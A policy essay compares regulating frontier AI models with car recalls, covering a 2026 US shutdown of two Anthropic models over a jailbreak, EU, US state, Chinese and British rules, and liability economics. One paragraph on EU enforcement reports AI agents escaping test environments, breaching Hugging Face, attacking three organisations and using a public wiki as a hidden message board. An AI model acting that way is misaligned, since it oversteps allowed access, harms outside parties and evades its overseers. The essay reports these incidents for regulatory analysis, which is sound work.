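
*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought this up on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios.

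The two sides describe the next day differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

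At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. By about 10 p.m., nine hours after the first demand, both models were offline for everyone.

Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a user in Paris, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, a rule about foreigners led to a shutdown for Americans too. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that people do not state their nationality when they open an account and can easily disguise their location.

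Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was valid. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework at least plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a few named countries but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality.

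### Was there a defect?

Anthropic complied, but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release a new model under that standard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every other model the company tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had also shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

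General Motors won its brake case in 1988 with a similar argument, that its cars did no worse than comparable ones. But carmakers can argue their case before regulators order a recall, while export rules let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter with immediate effect.

In reply to the comparison with weaker models, a government official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the few flaws in the Amazon report mattered less than what a better version of the same bypass might unlock. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Albergotti could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

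Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Critics suspected that the administration held a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic that year after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection.

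The published evidence favours Anthropic on whether the bypass itself was dangerous, although the company produced most of it. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the order as stopping the exports first and judging the technical merits later. The best argument for the order is that, if officials really feared a cyber weapon, a mistaken pause of a few days could do less harm than waiting a few days to act. That reasoning supports a short suspension with a prompt technical review, but Fable stayed offline for almost three weeks.

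### The terms of its return

On 26 June the Commerce Department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

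According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious use, search for security weaknesses itself and contribute to standards for later models. It also promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The recall had ended in an approval, although Congress had passed no law setting a standard for recalling or approving a model.

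The model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and sends them to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that the returned model was worse than the one they had lost, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A stricter safeguard usually makes a model less useful to some users, unlike a new air bag inflator, which does not make a car slower.

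### What a sudden withdrawal costs

Fable 5 was shut down after three days on sale, but some customers already depended on it. Legion LegalTech, an American software company, sued the US government and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion was seeking an injunction, so it had reason to describe the damage in strong terms. But Nolan reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable too.

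Opus 4.8 remained available, so most customers could switch to it, though businesses may have to do more than select a different model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to find every internal tool that called the withdrawn models, and to check whether contracts, data rules or validation procedures required a review before they used a substitute. Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis, writing for the consultancy Gartner, warned companies not to rely on the developer's automatic fallback for important work.

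The shutdown also stopped organisations from using Mythos 5 to repair their own software for two weeks or longer. If the model was as good at finding flaws as both sides believed, some flaws went unfixed for longer as a result. Politicians in France and Britain concluded that their countries relied too heavily on technology that the US government could switch off.

A model that hospitals and banks have used for a year is much harder to withdraw than a new one, so a regulator may hesitate to recall it even when the evidence is good. By contrast, drivers can usually keep using a recalled car until the repair is ready, which is one reason authorities can order so many recalls.

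### Remedies short of a shutdown

Developers have several ways to reduce a danger without removing the model, and the two withdrawals between them involved most of these.

| Remedy | Where developers used it | How long it took | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions | GPT-4o, as a stopgap | Hours | Reduces the fault without removing it |
| Return to an earlier version | GPT-4o | About 24 hours | Needs a safe earlier version |
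| Stricter classifier | Fable 5 | Less than three weeks | Blocks more harmless requests |
| Weaker model for risky requests | Fable 5, from launch | Already in place | Fails if the classifier misses the request |
| Access for named organisations only | Mythos 5, from 26 June | Two weeks of negotiation | Everyone else loses the model |

Rollback works well for a bad update, because the previous version did nearly the same job. It is less useful when the danger comes from a new ability. Rolling back Fable 5 would have meant returning to Opus 4.8, which would have had the same effect as a withdrawal for anyone who needed Fable's abilities.

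A narrower remedy might have worked in June. Anthropic was already sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and it could perhaps have redirected all software-security requests just as crudely while it trained the new classifier. Most Fable users would have kept their model. This would not have addressed the government's concern about who had access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic could remove individual customers. Several weeks earlier, it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, according to a source quoted by Herrera and Nolan.

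Choosing the right remedy requires some agreement about how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first of these. The scale would be more convincing if somebody other than the developer did the scoring, since Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

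### What would replace crash reports and complaints?

Car regulators learn about defects from drivers, manufacturers and wrecks. User reports exposed the GPT-4o fault quickly, but such reports will miss many other faults. A person who gets a model to help with a crime doesn't want to report it, and someone who enjoys being flattered may click the thumbs-up. The state trooper in Wisconsin had a car with its key in the wrong position as evidence, but the victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell whether a model helped the attacker.

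Developers have better records than carmakers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly so that it can find attacks spread over many requests, and an investigator can read what the user asked and what the model answered. After 30 days the company deletes almost all of it, so a harm that takes months to appear may leave little to examine. Records also help only if someone reviews them, and Anthropic long failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its own classifiers.

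Outside researchers are a third source. Anthropic has opened a programme through which they can submit bypasses, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The June episode may make some researchers more careful about whom they tell. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. If a report of a minor flaw can get a product pulled from the market in a day, companies will want to keep such reports private.

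A regulator would also need to know how often people use a model. Fifty reports of dangerous answers imply a much higher rate if the model has handled a million requests than if it has handled a trillion. American investigators had to ask Tesla for its cars' mileage before they could calculate a crash rate, and an AI regulator would have to ask developers for usage figures. Some governments now require reports of serious incidents, but these rules cover only incidents the developer has noticed.

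### Harm that outlasts the model

A recall prevents only harm that has not yet happened. The GPT-4o update had been out for less than a week when it was recalled, so the recall probably prevented most of the harm it would have done. But when the harm comes from a single event, a recall may prevent none of it. If a model has helped someone make a biological weapon, switching the model off still leaves that person with the instructions and the weapon.

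A cyberattack can also finish before the model behind it is shut down. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to compromise the British institute's hardest test network, while Anthropic's withdrawal took nine hours from the first demand. The test network had no active defenders, so a real attack might take longer, but the government would have to notice the attack and trace it to a model before it could demand a withdrawal.

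Withdrawing a model is less effective against harms that emerge slowly. A model might introduce subtle security flaws into the software it writes, and thousands of companies might install that software before anyone notices the pattern. Withdrawing the model would prevent new flaws but leave the old ones in place. Each company would then have to find and repair the flaws in its own code. That process would be much more like a car recall, in which repairs are delayed and some owners can't be found.

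### Copies that nobody can call back

The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install the new version. The closest case among recalled products is the child seat, because the manufacturer often doesn't know who bought it. Recalling a model is harder, because parents want a safe seat, while people who downloaded a model to misuse it have every reason to keep the faulty version. They can also retrain it to remove whatever safeguards it had.

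The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies. A government could order those companies to stop offering a model. That would reduce casual misuse, but a well-funded group with its own computers could keep using the model.

An open-weight model can also undermine the recall of a closed one. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that has published the weights of several of its models, was among the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests. If attackers can download a model with an equivalent ability, removing that ability from Fable 5 protects very little. A recall order would be much more effective if the ability were available only through one company's servers.

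Stolen weights are worse in one respect, because the developer may not know that a copy exists. The thief can run the model without classifiers, and shutting down the official service does not affect the copy. Someone can also use distillation to copy a model without stealing its weights. They send the model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but a recall does not affect it either. Fable's classifiers screen for distillation and route suspected attempts to Opus 4.8, but this works only before the answers are sent.

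The useful checks happen before any of these copies exist, while there is still only one copy of the model to control. At that stage, an examiner can assess whether the model is safe to publish, or whether its developer protects the weights well enough.

### Models that never leave the company

The Commerce order did apply inside Anthropic, barring foreign employees from using the two models. Rozenshtein noted that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a government willing to block a model could also forbid hazardous work within companies, such as fully automating AI development.

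Officials can act only against a model they know about. A model used only inside the company has no customers to complain and no outside researchers looking for ways around its safeguards, so the company's own monitoring may be the only source of evidence. The staff who review that evidence work for the people who want to keep using the model. By the time they raise an alarm, the model may have written part of the company's software or helped train its successor, which would keep running after the original was switched off.

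## Which approach do governments apply to frontier AI now?

Developers in the European Union, the United States and Britain can all legally release a frontier model without government approval. China comes closest to requiring it. For AI, the European Union and the United States have partly swapped the approaches they take to cars. The Union approves cars before sale but lets AI developers assess their own models. The American government lets carmakers certify their own cars, but in June 2026 it forced one AI developer to take its newest models offline and, two weeks later, got another to hold back a launch.

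| Government | Before release | After release | Closest arrangement for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer assesses its own model and reports to the Commission | The Commission can investigate, fine, and seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall | American self-certification with recall |
| California, New York, Illinois | The developer publishes its own safety framework | The state receives incident reports and can penalise violations | Self-certification without a recall power |
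| United States (federal) | No legal duty, but officials test models and have asked a developer to wait | Export controls, used once | Informal pre-market approval |
| China | The provider of a public service passes a security assessment and files with the regulator | The regulator can suspend the service | Type approval |
| Britain | The developer may offer its model for testing | No special powers over models | None |

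### The developer's duties under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add unreported models to the group. The article does not require the developer to wait for a reply before release.

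Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model against cyberattack. The developer does all of this itself, and no official has to agree with its conclusions before the model goes on sale.

A voluntary code gives the details in its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. A developer that signs the code defines its own levels of risk, explains which ones it considers acceptable, and decides whether its model falls within them. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached, and the developer must leave a margin for error, for example in case its tests missed an ability. If the risk is too high, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it or recall it until it fixes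 the problem.

Before release, the developer also writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples are too few to reveal a rare failure, but they could show that a test was badly designed, and the AI Office can ask for more.

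The code is stricter about outside testing after release. Unless a model is similar to one already judged safe, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. METR had weaker terms when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

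Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while Meta has refused, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets its duties in another adequate way, and can expect more requests for information.

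### What the Commission can do to a model

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can first demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission can demand far more access than any outside evaluator has described getting from a developer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lists model weights, source code and everything that the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off the logs that would show what the examiners did, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for a known test, as Volkswagen did. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider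 any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the past year.

The last step is the European Commission's *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Ignoring a request can lead to a fine. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on recalls does not repeat that condition. A developer facing a recall would surely ask a court whether the condition still applies. The article also doesn't specify how to recall copies that users have already downloaded.

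Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with European competition cases, in which companies often avoid a finding that they broke the law by promising to change their conduct.

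The July regulation lets the Commission act faster. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission could therefore stop a launch if the Model Report alarmed it, but it would have to act on its own initiative and point to a violation. A European car authority, by contrast, must refuse a dangerous car even if the car meets every rule. This difference may be small in practice, because the duty to reduce systemic risks is so broad that a plainly dangerous model would probably violate it.

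### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office began enforcement gently. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and said that one important thing would not change in August. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), new channels for information did open, including one through which developers' staff can report violations securely and another for companies that build on someone else's model. These channels could partly play the role that drivers' complaints play in car regulation.

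The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that more than 30 developers received them, mostly companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office.

The Commission soon faced harder cases. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. OpenAI's leaders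 had reportedly known for weeks. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether the company met its duty to report promptly, much the same problem American investigators had with General Motors.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models in extreme cases, but it has not done so. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's breaches. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first real trial of the rules. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open within weeks. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

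The cases may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment, while legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. If the doubters are right, the Act does not apply to a model until its developer puts it on the market, even if the model causes serious harm before then.

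### Why this looks like American car regulation

A European AI developer vouches for its own product, roughly as an American carmaker does, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards. The Commission issues no certificate, so it lacks the power that eventually made Volkswagen confess, which was the power to withhold one.

European AI rules are looser than American car rules in one respect. An American carmaker certifies that its cars meet the government's standards, while an AI developer in Europe sets its own standard for passing. The AI Office can object if that standard is too lax, but it has no published threshold to enforce. The limits of current tests are a fair excuse for not setting one.

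Europe is better placed in other respects. NHTSA gets no safety report before a car goes on sale and has no power to examine the car's design in advance. The Commission can also impose much larger fines, up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. The limit Congress set for recall violations in 2015 is $105 million.

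Staffing is a weak point in both. Soares reports that at the end of July the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more. The present staff already outnumbers the American defects office of 2015 and has far fewer companies to watch. But an examination as thorough as METR's assessment of Anthropic's research would occupy several people for months, so the AI Office could run only a few at a time alongside its other work.

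### Three American states

California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (signed that December) and Illinois's SB 315 (approved in 2026) all require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they look for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same core in the European code, but the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. The American laws focus on catastrophes, which they define by thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

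| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside audit | Optional; the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, on the same terms | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Varies with the law's own categories |
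| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Set separately by the statute |

California's law also covers some activity before release. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement applies even to models that are never sold, but the state learns only what the developer's own assessment found.

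None of the three laws sets a standard that a model must pass. A developer writes its own framework and must follow it, so it can be punished mainly for breaking its promises or misleading people about them. This binds a developer more than a purely voluntary policy, which a company can quietly drop, but it also gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

The laws took this shape because stricter versions failed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to CSIS, none of the three newer laws includes that duty. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The same requirement was dropped from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that only the modest bills, which mirror what the industry already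 does, became law. Mashaw and Harfst likewise complained that NHTSA's rules mirrored existing industry practice.

Supporters defend the laws as a way to find out what stricter rules should contain. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting developers to design their own safeguards while giving officials enough information to check them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually wary of regulation, also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is good as long as someone checks the information, which NHTSA failed to do with its reports on the Cobalt.

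The penalties are unlikely to deter frontier developers. A million dollars is less than Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA, and these developers are much larger than Cruise. Bad publicity and later lawsuits probably worry them more.

### A federal order that disclaims licensing

The federal government was initially hostile to rules of this kind. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. That hostility eased in April 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering a process that would have amounted to pre-market approval, with powerful models released only "after they've been proven safe".

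The order that Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, was milder. It set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does much of the testing. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has since added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

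Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

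A delay of twelve days is far shorter than the Dutch examination of Tesla's driving software. But outsiders don't know what the officials did in those twelve days, what they feared, or what persuaded them.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the order called for, but did not publish it. A week earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had said it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover, and whether it was really voluntary. Because the framework is unpublished, the public still can't answer these questions, and several senators have written to the administration to ask.

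### Is it licensing?

Critics from different political camps describe the current US approach as de facto licensing. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "a licensing system in disguise". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, reaches the same conclusion. Both argue that a developer who has seen the government take a competitor's product off the market will treat its requests as orders.

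Londoño opposes an approval agency for AI like the FDA, but thinks it would be better than the present arrangement, in which companies negotiate in private with officials who have set no public standard. An agency with a mandate from Congress must give technical reasons for its decisions, publish them, and let companies appeal. The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. It points to the administration's other disputes with Anthropic, and imagines a government that gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other. It accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review.

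According to the administration and the text of the order, developers take part voluntarily and the government licenses nothing. This is legally correct for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could have said no and no statute would have made its launch illegal. The administration also never described the export controls as part of the testing programme, and viewed them as a response to a specific threat to national security.

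The critics' account describes more accurately how decisions get made. The Commerce Secretary called the return of Fable 5 an approval, and OpenAI waited for an answer before launching widely. For customers, a developer that needs an official's agreement before release is effectively under pre-market approval, whether or not a statute requires that agreement.

Londoño goes too far when he writes that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, since Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 for testing and heard no objection. The episode instead suggests that passing the tests doesn't protect developers, which is in a way worse for them. An American AI developer has to wait as a European carmaker does for approval, but doesn't receive permission at the end.

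The critics also have little evidence for describing this as a system. Their case depends on two companies' models within a month, during a scare about hacking, and officials may have improvised more than they planned.

### Auditors by the end of the year

The administration's next step looked more like self-certification. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December, after meeting a task force under the director of national intelligence, the companies accepted deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027,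 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. The companies choose the auditors and write the internal standards. European carmakers also choose and pay their technical services, but an approval authority supervises those services, while no supervisor for AI auditors appears in the published deadlines. An auditor that finds a problem can tell the company's board, and perhaps the task force, but nothing in the commitments would let it delay a release.

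The accord may still matter because an auditor inside the company can examine models that have not gone on sale, which most of the other arrangements do not cover. Once a company has an auditor under contract, a later law requiring an audit also becomes much easier to pass and to obey. For now, Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit.

### China's filing system

China regulates the public service more than the model behind it. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could, the company must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. This process is called a filing but works much like type approval. The company prepares the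 assessment, officials review it and can test the service themselves, and a chatbot cannot lawfully open to the public until the process is complete.

Unlike the Western systems, the Chinese system also has a numerical pass mark. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample were acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

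The questions, however, mostly concern what the model may say, starting with political content, then discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. A model could answer them all correctly and still be able to break into a company network. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover models used only internally. China shows that a government can run pre-release checks on a large number of AI services, but it provides much less evidence about whether such checks can catch the dangers that worry people about frontier models.

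### Voluntary testing in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testing bodies in the world. Developers let it test their models voluntarily, and no law requires them to. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but in December 2026 ministers were still resisting calls to make testing compulsory.

Their position has some merit. Developers share unreleased models and confidential details with the institute partly because it cannot punish them. A legal duty might bring in the companies that stay away, but it might also make the others more guarded.

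But the institute has to rely on developers to act on its findings. Anthropic launched Fable 5 even though the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of the model. Anthropic may have been right to go ahead, but under British law nobody else had a say in the decision.

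## When is approval worth its delay?

An approval rule delays every new model, including the safe ones, to stop a few dangerous ones. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how well other measures would deal with the dangerous ones after release. Economists have studied the same choice for factories, drugs and aircraft since the 1970s.

### Inspecting beforehand or paying afterwards

In 1977 the economist Donald Wittman described the choice between regulating beforehand and imposing liability afterward as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. A city can inspect restaurant kitchens, or it can let customers sue when the food makes them ill. *Regulation versus Litigation* adds that regulators tend to apply rules designed by experts, while courts tend to apply broader standards and leave the decision to judges and juries without special knowledge.

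Most of this work compares regulation with liability, a firm's duty to pay for the harm it causes, rather than with recalls. Both usually take effect only after people have started using a product and somebody has linked a problem to it. But liability leaves the firm to decide whether to withdraw the product, while a recall order does not.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four considerations for choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, knowledge and running costs favour liability. A developer usually knows its model better than any official does, and courts deal only with models that cause harm, whereas examiners must test every model.

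One argument for regulation is that a developer may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, or may never be sued for it. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could prevent a 1 percent chance of $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. It may pay nothing if the victims can't trace the harm to its model.

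Shavell concluded that liability suits typical accidents, and that significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. The catastrophic risks of frontier models look more like those hazards. But regulators rarely know how much harm each firm could do, so a single standard will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, treats this as the main flaw of regulation. In its model, combining regulation with liability generally works better than using either alone. The standard then governs the less dangerous firms, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous ones to exceed it.

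### When firms must guess what a court will want

Liability can go wrong even if firms can pay and victims always sue. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) examines negligence, under which a firm pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. The firm has to guess how much care the court will require.

Suppose an extra round of testing costs 10 and lowers the expected harm from 40 to 25. Society should want the testing, since it prevents 15 of expected harm. If the developer thinks it has a 50 percent chance of losing in court with or without the tests, testing lowers its expected payments from 20 to 12.5. That saves it 7.5, less than the tests cost, so it skips them. But if it thinks the tests would cut its chance of losing from 90 percent to 10 percent, its expected payments fall from 36 to 2.5. It would then spend up to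 33.5 on tests that are worth 15 to society.

When firms have very little idea what a court will require, they take too little care, and a minimum safety standard helps. When they have a fairly good idea, they may take too much care, and a minimum standard makes things worse. The paper's example of the first case is genetic engineering, then a new technology, and its example of the second is car accidents. Frontier models are closer to genetic engineering because no court has much experience with harm from them.

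Kolstad and colleagues found that a regulator who adds a minimum standard to negligence liability should generally set it below the level of care that is best for society, because the threat of a lawsuit induces further care. They suggest using regulation alone where a suit has no chance of succeeding, for instance because a harm is so new that its consequences are unclear, though people suspect they would be catastrophic. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the published version, showed that the argument needs one more mild assumption.

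### Testing, approval and withdrawal in one model

These papers treat regulation as a fixed standard, so they leave out learning about the product over time. Henry and colleagues combine testing, approval, withdrawal and liability in one mathematical model. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Let *q* be the probability that it is good, given the evidence so far.

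Before release, the firm pays for tests, and everyone sees the results. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, possibly at a different speed, but society now bears the consequences. It gains *v*<sub>G</sub> per unit of time if the product is good and loses an amount *h* per unit of time if it is bad, so the expected benefit at any moment is

*q* × *v*<sub>G</sub> − (1 − *q*) × *h*.

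A regulator who could make every decision would use three thresholds. It would abandon the product if *q* fell below the lowest, release it once *q* reached the highest, and withdraw it later if *q* fell below the middle one. Suppose a good product brings a gain of 10 a year and a bad one a loss of 40. The expected benefit is then zero at *q* = 80 percent. The regulator should leave a product on sale when *q* is slightly lower than that, because further use may show that the product is good, and the regulator can still withdraw it if it does not. But it should require a higher *q* to approve a new product, because testing can continue without exposing the public. A regulator could therefore be right to refuse a new model while leaving an equally doubtful one on sale.

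In practice the firm makes some of these decisions, and its interests differ from society's. In the model it earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would skip testing, release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

A good product also benefits people who don't pay for it. If an AI model helps a scientist find a drug, the patients gain but the developer earns only its usual fee. The size of the benefit that the developer isn't paid for largely determines which regulatory tool works best.

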